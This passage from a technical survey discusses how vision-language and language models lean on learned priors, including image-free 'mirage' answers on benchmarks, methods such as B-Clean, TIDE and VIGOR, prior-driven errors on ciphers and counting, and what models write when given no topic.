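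These figures overstate how much of the models' skill remains without images because they do not subtract chance. If a model scores 70% on a yes-or-no test with images, guessing at random without them would score about 50%, a mirage score of 0.71. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam with images, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without the images (877 of 2,000 questions) and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 0.67. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores gives a retained share of (43.9 − 20) / (65.5 − 20), or about 0.52.

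The same calculation is possible for three models on three benchmarks, assuming five answer options per question on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and four on MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
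| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The correction matters most for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them. Its figures also conflict with a central claim in the paper that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. It scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them, and it scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points. The figures without images come from the paper's account of a later experiment, so they may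 reflect a separate run. If so, mirage scores vary noticeably between runs.

Even after the correction, the models kept between a quarter and two thirds of their above-chance performance. Some of this performance reflects sound inference, since a medical question often describes the patient's symptoms, and a doctor could rule out several options without seeing the scan. Asadi and colleagues accept that models use images, but argue that a benchmark for visual understanding should not reward answers that make no use of them.

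In their most extreme example, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

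This is a partial-input baseline, like the models that Poliak and colleagues trained on hypotheses without premises. It shows that a model trained on similar questions can infer many of ReXVQA's answers from the wording of the questions and options. Neither the radiologists nor the leading models had that training, so the result does not show that those models used the same cues. Still, it makes a high score on ReXVQA poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

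### Telling the model that the image is missing

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model to guess without it. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this finds all such questions. They gave GPT-5.1 the usual prompt without the image, then a version that said "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower with the added text on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the added text in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the added text made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 tries.

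Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has at least two modes. In guess mode, it reasons cautiously from the text, while in mirage mode it behaves as if it had an image and picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark. The drop in accuracy is compatible with this but doesn't require two modes. The added text says that the image is missing, invites a guess and asks for a reason, and any of these could have lowered accuracy. The text also makes the prompt look less like the original benchmark, which may matter if the questions were in the model's training data. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

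Adding each part of the text separately would show which one causes the drop, and repeating the test on unpublished questions would show how much depends on familiarity. Until then, the two modes are best treated as a description of how GPT-5.1 behaved with two prompts. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess will fail to identify some questions that it can answer without the image.

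Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for separate mechanisms inside two open models. They suggest that a model sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They asked the models questions with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and "non-mirage" if the model, when not shown the image, said it could not answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the model's activations.

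When trained on pairs of examples that shared an image and had nearly the same question, the classifiers were 72% to 75% accurate on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, but only 57% to 68% on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that VQA-RAD mostly leads models to imagine images, while the other benchmarks trigger a mix of both mechanisms, which makes the signal less consistent. For one model, they also compared the log-probability of the correct answer after each question with its log-probability after only "What is the answer?" On average, the full question raised the log-probability by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the text of VQA-RAD's questions seems to offer little help.

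This is indirect evidence, since the benchmarks differ in many other ways. A "mirage-like" label also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, since the answer may have had two causes, each sufficient on its own. Another type of classifier reached 96% to 98% on VQA-RAD, but it used the difference between activations with and without the image, which is close to how the researchers assigned the labels. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. It differs from the one in *Mirage* because both of its proposed mechanisms could operate when nobody has told the model that the image is missing.

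### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose *B-Clean*, a method for comparing models on existing benchmarks. Each model first answers every question without the images. The researchers then delete any question that at least one model got right and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images included. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions with hidden patterns, but they did not use it here.

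With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this left 240 of 1,042 questions on MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro. The models' scores mostly fell:

| Model | MicroVQA, before → after | MedXpertQA-MM, before → after | MMMU-Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 76.0% → 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 22.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
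| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 23.2% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean also deletes questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently and at random on a five-option test, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the method would delete that share even if the text contained no clues to the answers. With four options, it would delete 58%. B-Clean actually deleted 74% to 77%, so the text clearly helped the models, but luck could still explain much of the deletion.

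Deleting these questions also lowers scores for a reason unrelated to vision. Suppose a model can read the image in 60% of cases and otherwise picks the same default option, which is right one time in five. It scores 60% plus a fifth of 40%, or 68%. B-Clean deletes every question on which the default option is correct, so all the remaining default answers are wrong. The score drops to 60%, even though the model reads images as well as before and no question was answerable from its text.

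GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. This may be because those questions are the ones it got wrong without the image, so any tendency to repeat its wrong answers would push its score below chance.

Asadi and colleagues emphasise that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, but they finished one or two points apart on about 430 and 510 questions, which is within sampling error. The change on MMMU-Pro is more informative: GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro disappeared. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

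### Why training leaves room for mirages

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers a mathematical explanation in two parts. The first part concerns how much a model loses in training by ignoring images. Call the question Q, the image V and the correct answer A. Training minimises the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This loss has two components:

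loss = entropy of the answer, given what the model uses + KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

The divergence disappears when the model's probabilities are exactly right, so the lowest possible loss is the entropy. A model that uses both question and image can get down to H(A | Q, V), and a model that uses only the question can get down to H(A | Q). The cost of ignoring the image is the difference:

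H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 90% of the X-rays in a training set, and the X-ray always shows whether there is one. A model that reads the X-rays perfectly has a loss of 0, while a model that ignores them and always gives "no" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.47 bits per question. If 99% of the answers are "no", a model that always gives "no" a probability of 99% has a loss of only 0.08 bits, so training does little to make it use the image.

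This argument applies only where the text already predicts most answers. Across the paper's ten sets of questions, which ranged from chest X-rays to documents, the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Where the gain is large, a model that ignores the image gets many more answers wrong, so training should discourage it from doing so.

The second part applies even to a model that reads images perfectly. Ordinary training examples always include the right image, so the loss never depends on what the model does when the image is blank, missing or wrong. The paper suggests that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that would usually accompany the question:

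p(a | q, ∅) = Σ p(a | q, v) × p(v | q), summed over possible images v

Under the formula, if 60% of the training photos that accompany questions about moles show melanoma, the model will answer "melanoma" about 60% of the time when there is no photo. This would explain why diagnoses of missing images lean towards disease. However, the paper assumes this averaging without deriving it. The formula also does not explain why models often decline to answer, or why Claude diagnosed a "mole" but not a "lesion".

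An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports the idea that ordinary training can encourage mirages. After the researchers fine-tuned the model only on questions with the correct images, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. The training seems to have erased most of the model's tendency to decline to answer.

### Training a model to decline

The paper's remedy, *TIDE*, has two stages. The first aims to make the model distinguish the correct image from wrong ones. In the version that the paper analyses mathematically, each candidate image gets a score:

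log p(correct answer | question, image) − log p(correct answer | question, blank)

This is the pointwise mutual information between the image and the answer. A softmax turns the scores of, say, five candidate images into probabilities, and training rewards a high probability for the correct image. A model that ignores images gives all five the same score, so each gets a probability of one fifth and the loss is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the images carry some information about the answers, using them can reduce this loss, so the paper proves that in this case no model that ignores images is optimal under the combined loss.

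The researchers did not use this version in TIDE. Its first stage instead compares the network's representation of the question with its representation of each image, without using the answer, and the theorem does not cover that comparison. When the researchers trained a model with the theorem's version as a check, its mirage rate stayed close to the original. This may be because the blank-image term in the formula is the same for all five candidates and cancels out, so the training does not teach the model how to respond to a blank image.

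The second stage addresses that directly. It shows the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. The target response is the answer for the correct image and a refusal for the other three.

The researchers applied TIDE to ten models, some of them more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. On 1,000 new questions, mirage rates for blank and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the remaining errors are:

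| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage on a black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage on a wrong image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage on a wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False refusal with the correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False refusals increased as mirages fell. Among the four Qwen runs, false refusal rates ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% and were highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. In one run, InternVL3-8B's mirage rate fell to 2.9%, but on questions with the correct image, the model refused 44.3% and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A model that refused everything would have a mirage rate of zero, so the two rates have to be interpreted together.

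The improvement comes mainly from the examples with blank and wrong images. The second stage alone reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate to 6.1% on a development set. Training with black images but no wrong ones eliminated mirages on black images, but the model still produced them for 91.6% of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images left the mirage rate at 77.3%. The model apparently learns to recognise the kinds of unsuitable image it was trained on. On MMStar, a benchmark outside the training data, the full method reduced mirages from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. Comparison with human judgements suggests that the automatic judge overcounts mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

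A separate program can also check the image before the user sees an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, an existing image-and-text model, to measure how well each picture matches its question. Without the check, mirage rates among 14 models ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%, and the check reduced the rate to 7.5%. In the TIDE experiments, the best checks of this kind had about the same mirage rate as the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But they left fewer correct answers on questions with the right image, 38% to 40% compared with 45%, because a check can only block an answer. Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7.0%, with 38.0% false refusals.

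Deciding when to decline is harder if the image is present but damaged. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degraded medical images that the model MedGemma had classified correctly. At the noise level where the paper places the breaking point, MedGemma still diagnosed 166 of 256 retinal photographs, and about 97 of those diagnoses were wrong. At the corresponding level of blur, it diagnosed only 41. On photographs of skin lesions, it essentially never declined under either kind of damage, so a model that recognises one type of unusable image may not recognise another.

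### Checking each word against a missing image

Comparing outputs with and without the image can also help when a model has an image but gives it too little weight. *Visual contrastive decoding* runs the model on the real image and on a distorted one, then lowers the scores of tokens that remain likely when the image is distorted. A simple form squares each token's probability given the real image and divides the result by its probability given the distorted one.

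Suppose a model assigns "Labrador" a probability of 0.55 and "dachshund" 0.40 when given a photo, but 0.60 and 0.05 when the photo is distorted. Each answer's score is its probability with the original photo, squared, divided by its probability with the distorted one. Labrador scores 0.55² / 0.60, or 0.50, and dachshund scores 0.40² / 0.05, or 3.2, so the answer changes to dachshund. Like dividing out a null preference, this helps if the model had underused the photo but does harm if 0.55 was already a sensible estimate.

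*VIGOR* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison to change the order in which a model fills in words. It works with *diffusion language models*, which start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order. These models usually fill the positions where they are most confident first, and every later choice depends on those words. In one example, the prompt mentions a golf club and the picture shows the basketball player Stephen Curry. The model may fill in "golf" early because the prompt makes it likely, and then describe Curry as a golfer.

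At each step, VIGOR runs the model once with the image and once without it. If c is the probability of the leading candidate at a position with the image and c₀ is the probability of the same candidate without it, the position's score is:

(c − c₀) + ln(c / c₀)

If "golf" has a probability of 0.90 with the image and 0.85 without it, it scores 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. If "Curry" has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10, it scores 0.50 + 1.79 = 2.29. The model fills in "Curry" first, although it was less confident in that word than in "golf", and can use the name when it fills in the rest. VIGOR never directly changes the leading candidate at a position, but that candidate may change once other words are filled in.

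Chen and colleagues tested VIGOR on two models, LLaDA-V and Lumina-DiMOO. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, average accuracy rose by 4.7 points for LLaDA-V and 2.6 points for Lumina-DiMOO. The share of short captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture fell from 32.7% to 24.8% for LLaDA-V and from 33.3% to 26.1% for Lumina-DiMOO, with smaller improvements for longer captions. VIGOR also beat visual contrastive decoding on every part of POPE, although the researchers had to adapt that method from models that write from left to right. VIGOR requires a second run of the model at every step. It can't help when the image was never supplied, because both runs then receive the same input and every position scores zero.

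## Common answers that override a correct computation

In some tasks, the input fully determines the correct answer, so how common an answer is should not matter. A message in a simple cipher has exactly one correct decoding, however odd the decoded text, and the correct count for a list of 29 letters is 29, even though "30" is more common in print. Language models nevertheless make more mistakes on such tasks when the correct answer is rare text. Sometimes they work out every part of the answer correctly and then write something more common.

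### Rare answers to fixed-rule tasks

Language models learn which strings are likely as they learn to predict text, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that this would affect the models' answers even where only a fixed rule should matter. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, mostly without asking for step-by-step reasoning. They claim only that rare answers are harder for such models than common ones, not that the models cannot produce them.

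One task was to decode *rot-13*, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a sentence from a news site, but 13% when the answer was a jumble of words. Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, and the coded messages were about equally improbable. GPT-4 was also much less accurate on improbable answers when it reversed the order of a list of words (97% against 53%) and when it translated from Pig Latin (83% against 28%).

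A jumble could be harder to decode for other reasons, so McCoy and colleagues also changed single words in ordinary sentences. For example, "others" became "otters", and "of their own" became "of their owl". When decoding these sentences, both models wrote the common word more often than the correct one. The same tendency would help if the sender had made a typing error.

The explanation applies Bayes' rule to a model's outputs. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to

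P(input | output) × P(output)

With a fixed rule, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the rule imperfectly leaves some probability for wrong answers. Suppose the coded letters favour "otters" over "others" by 50 to 1, while "others" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. The model then favours "others" by 20 to 1. If it had learned the cipher well enough for the letters to favour "otters" by 100,000 to 1, it would favour "otters" by 100 to 1 with the same prior. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry it out.

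The prior should therefore matter most when a model has barely learned the rule. On rot-10, which is much rarer online than rot-13, some of GPT-4's answers were almost unrelated to the message, including one that was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

Word frequency does not explain every error. When decoding another rare cipher, GPT-4 turned "This decision" into "This decryption", although "decryption" is much rarer. The instructions to decode a cipher seem to have made related words more likely in the answer, as in the contextual entrainment that Niu and colleagues describe.

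Accuracy also depends on how common the task is, separately from how common the answer is. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. Both models were also much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, even though the correct answers were the same in both versions.

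### From "infidel" to "infield"

In their study of the prior distribution, Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, whose weights are public. In one example, the model has to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. It writes out all seven steps correctly, which spells "infidel", but then gives its final answer as "infield", an anagram. The correct word begins with the token "inf". The model instead produced the more likely token "in" and continued with "field".

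This is unusually clear evidence that a common answer can override a correct computation, because the right letters were already in the text and can be read without looking inside the network.

The evidence from counting is less clear. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 how many letters were in a row of up to 100 identical ones. It did well when the answer was a multiple of ten but scored 0% on most other lengths, and most numbers never appeared among its answers. They take its success on round numbers as a sign that it can count some sequences. However, a model that estimated the length and rounded to the nearest ten would be right on every multiple of ten and no other length, without counting exactly.

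On the third task, forming acronyms, Llama 3 again did better when the answer was a common word. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added two tasks where they expected a prior to have little influence: multiplying two three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times. The correct answers to these tasks are all rare strings, so a prior should not favor any of them much.

*Benford's Curse* (2025) suggests that multiplication is not a perfect control. It used seven kinds of numerical problem whose correct answers contain each digit equally often. When Mistral 7B made a mistake, its first wrong digit tended to be small, and small digits are also more common in training text. A prior over digits can therefore affect a model's answer even when the whole number is too rare to have a noticeable prior of its own.

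### Finding the guess in the layers

Zhang and colleagues measured the prior using Llama 3's guesses before it saw the coded word. They kept the rest of the prompt as close as possible to the real one and did not mention that the answer was an English word. They recorded the scores the model gave to the first tokens of 10,000 seven-letter words.

The close match between the prompts matters because a model's number preferences can change with the task. Llama 3 favours multiples of ten when it counts, but *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, avoid them when asked to pick any number. A researcher who measured the prior for counting by asking for a random number could wrongly conclude that Llama 3 avoids multiples of ten when it counts.

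Zhang and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find the guesses inside the network as it decoded real words. In its last step, a model multiplies its final list of numbers by a matrix to get one score per token. The logit lens applies this matrix to the lists from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. At each layer, they compared the ranking of tokens by these scores with the ranking from the guess. They then counted the questions on which the two rankings had a statistically significant positive correlation.

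Most layers showed a significant correlation either on all questions or on none, but this measure exaggerates the contrast between layers. If a ranking has 1,000 tokens, a correlation of just 0.06 is significant, so a layer with a weak but consistent correlation would score as high as a layer with a strong one. The method also shows only where the two rankings are similar, not which layers cause the wrong answer.

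### Asking, training and steering

Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the prior's influence. The simplest method was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also fine-tuned the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples per task, with no answers shared between training and test, so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. Finally, they tried two ways of *steering* the model, which means changing its activations as it runs. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

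| Method | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Instruction not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning only the best layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Steering towards the context | 9.5% | – | 3.9% |
| Removing the token-frequency direction | 19.8% | – | 6.7% |

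The instruction helped a lot with counting and acronyms but hardly at all with the cipher. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all three tasks, and raised it more than on the two control tasks. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy declined as the lists got longer, rather than peaking at multiples of ten. Neither kind of steering worked well, although both target mechanisms that other researchers had found in language models.

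**Token frequency.** In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how language models, mainly small ones, behave when they are uncertain. The less confident Pythia 410M was, the closer its predicted probabilities came to each token's overall frequency in its public training text. This is a reasonable fallback when the context gives little information about the next word.

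They found individual neurons in the last layer that push the output towards or away from this distribution. Such a neuron changes the score of each token i in proportion to how common it is:

new score = old score + a × (log frequency of i − average log frequency)

If a is 0.1 and one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the odds in favour of the more common token rise by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about 2. To check that the neurons work this way, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, then repeated the test while holding the frequency part of the scores constant. For these neurons, much of the effect of fixing them disappeared in the second test.

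One of the neurons brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because Pythia on average predicts these tokens more often than they occur. Removing a frequency signal could therefore make a model favour common tokens either more or less.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital of France. They instructed the model either to use the statement or to ignore it and answer from memory. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this task and searched for the part of its activations that encoded the choice between context and memory.

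They found that a single direction in layer 16 was enough. If h is the list of numbers at that layer and u is a direction of length 1, the intervention is:

new h = h − (the part of h along u) + c × u

With no instruction in the prompt, setting c to 6 makes the model answer "London", and setting it to −6 makes it answer "Paris". This method got both answers right on 83% of items, compared with 95% when the prompt included the instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of items in the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which had not been trained on the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

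Steering was more effective when the model could copy the answer from the context, which may explain why it failed for Zhang and colleagues. "London" is already in the prompt, but the model has to compute a count or an acronym, so relying more on the prompt does not give it the answer. The frequency direction reflects how common each token is across all text. Removing it would leave much of the preference for "infield" intact, because the probability of "field" after "in" depends on the context.

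### Whether the model already has the right answer

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 already contains the information needed for the right answer, but that its prior leads it to a different one. The effect of the instruction supports this, since the added words contain no information about how to count or form acronyms. But the instruction might instead work by making the model more careful or by leading it to write out more steps. Comparing it with a neutral instruction such as "work carefully" would help distinguish these explanations.

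Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because training on thousands of examples, each seen 50 times, could teach the model a better procedure for joining letters into a word. Testing on new answers rules out memorisation, but not this possibility. The smaller gains on the control tasks are consistent with fine-tuning removing a prior, but multiplication may also be harder to learn.

A more direct approach is to train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the answer from the network's activations. Zhang and colleagues' probes did well when the test included answers from the training set, but their accuracy fell to nearly 0% on new answers. The probes had apparently learned to do the tasks instead of reading out an answer that was already in the activations.

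In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen base models almost always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers evenly. But probes could read the correct count from the activations at the end of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words they weren't trained on. Probe accuracy was lower at the position where the model has to answer.

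Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct answer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the default answer "1" by about 30%. However, they calculated this only from questions the model got wrong, where the correct answer necessarily ended up less probable than another. The same preference would help on words where the correct letter count is 1. The last layers may therefore promote a default answer whether it is right or wrong, and "1" is a sensible default because most letters that appear in an ordinary word appear only once.

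Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and the two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, even in the models that answered incorrectly. But each extra "apple" also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes could have been measuring prompt length.

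Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to late *MLP blocks*, the parts of a layer that process each token position separately. Llama 3.2 3B originally answered 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples. When he replaced the output of one such block with its average on lists of different words, the model answered 11, 11 and 13. It also answered 8, 9 and 14 for lists of 8, 9 and 15 apples, so the rest of the network must have contained at least an approximate count. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing the corresponding block never corrected a wrong answer, and the answer either stayed at 8 or changed to 16.

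These answers don't depend on the input, but they don't seem to reflect a preference for common numbers, because 14 is hardly a more natural answer than 10. The format also matters, since Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly when commas separated the words. A model can therefore override a good estimate for reasons unrelated to how common the answer is.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) uses stricter controls, including probes tested on counts absent from their training data. It examines models that give an even number when the correct count is odd, and attributes most of the late shift towards the wrong answer to an MLP block. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing the strength of the block's output revealed a trade-off between accuracy on even counts and accuracy on odd ones. A general preference for even numbers would produce this trade-off, because it helps on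 some lists and hurts on others.

### Larger models and reasoning models

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the latest direct test of the original tasks on a reasoning model. The model was OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a hidden chain of thought before it answers. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 points was no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38 points.

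o1-preview also used more tokens to reach improbable answers, a sign of difficulty that accuracy alone can miss. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but needed far more tokens for the second-letter version. Reasoning may help by strengthening the evidence from the input until it outweighs the prior. It doesn't always succeed, since Llama 3 also wrote out its steps and still gave the wrong answer, "infield".

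Evidence on model size is mixed. In Datta and colleagues' tests, models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made the same kinds of mistakes as smaller ones, and instruction tuning did not help much. In Venkatesh's test, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models could count the apples, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one could not. All of these models are small by current standards, and neither study let them reason before answering.

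Newer models still favor some common answers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked models how to divide up an investment. Without web search, 89% to 97% of the percentages that the GPT-5.4 family suggested were multiples of five. With web search, the share fell to between 63% and 69%. Rounding is not an error here, since there is no single correct division, but the results show that the preference for round numbers weakens when the models have more information.

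Newer models still fail on some fixed-rule tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested whether leading models could copy long strings of only "a" and "b". All of them became less accurate as the strings got longer. They also did worse when a string was a short pattern repeated many times with random changes. Repetition makes text more predictable, so a simple penalty for improbable answers would not explain this result. The models may lose their place among similar stretches of text. They may also restore the regular pattern where a letter has changed, which would be another case of the prior overriding the input. Counting how many errors fall on the changed letters would help distinguish these explanations.

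## What models write when given no topic, and how formatting changes it

A no-context ablation usually removes the evidence but keeps the task. Removing the task as well shows a model's prior most directly. If the prompt is only "Actually," or a full stop, hardly anything in it favours one subject over another, so the choice of subject comes almost entirely from the model.

### Thirty-six openings and no topic

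Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave prompts that named no topic to 16 open models from four families. They wrote 36 openings in six styles, including "You know,", "Let's break this down.", "I want to learn about something.", "Shall we explore something?", "This article presents" and bare punctuation. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000 texts. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, so the models received only the opening.

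One of the 16 models, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled each text with a subject. As a check, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled about 33,000 of the texts. All three labels matched for 63% of them, and the families differed in much the same ways whichever model did the labelling.

| Family | Distinctive subjects | Programming and maths together | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
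|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%), maths (24.6%) | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%) | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | Lowest of the four | 27.6% |

Religion is a small part of DeepSeek's output, but its share is more than 90 times that of GPT-OSS. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes exam questions because it was trained heavily on exam material. From a single text, a simple classifier could identify the model family 80% of the time, but the exact model only half the time.

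Each percentage is an average over the openings:

share of a subject = average of p(subject | opening) over the 36 openings

The share of each subject depends on the opening. After phrases like "This study analyzes", the models wrote more about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and punctuation mostly led to maths and programming. When Kwon and Zou split the openings into random halves with the same mix of styles, the two halves gave similar results, so the style of an opening seems to matter more than its exact words. They sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which may have made rare subjects even rarer.

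The subjects a model writes about unprompted are a poor guide to what it is good at. Fewer than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. This is only one example, but it fits what Bayes' rule suggests. A share of 0.2% means prior odds of about 1 to 500. If a question about a broken contract favours law by a million to one, it hardly matters whether the prior odds were 1 to 500 or 1 to 20.

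Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom check how closely unprompted text follows it. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) made this check on SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data and at most 1.7 billion parameters. The models wrote texts from an empty prompt or a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text", and also continued 1,210 documents written by people. For each text, the researchers searched the training data for the passage closest in meaning. The unprompted texts were closer to the training data than the continuations were at every length tested, from 50 to 500 tokens. Part of this gap may exist because the documents were not in the training data and led the models towards less familiar material.

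### Texts that never stop repeating

In 6.8% of Kwon and Zou's texts, the model began repeating a phrase and usually continued until it reached the token limit. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting, such as the marks that open and close a block of code. One of Llama's texts contained working links to someone's personal Facebook and Instagram accounts.

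Four polite phrases, including "let me know" and "feel free to", appeared in 28% of Qwen's repetitive texts and 27% of GPT-OSS's. The models probably learned these phrases from training on conversations. Leaving out the chat template therefore does not make a model behave as it did before that training.

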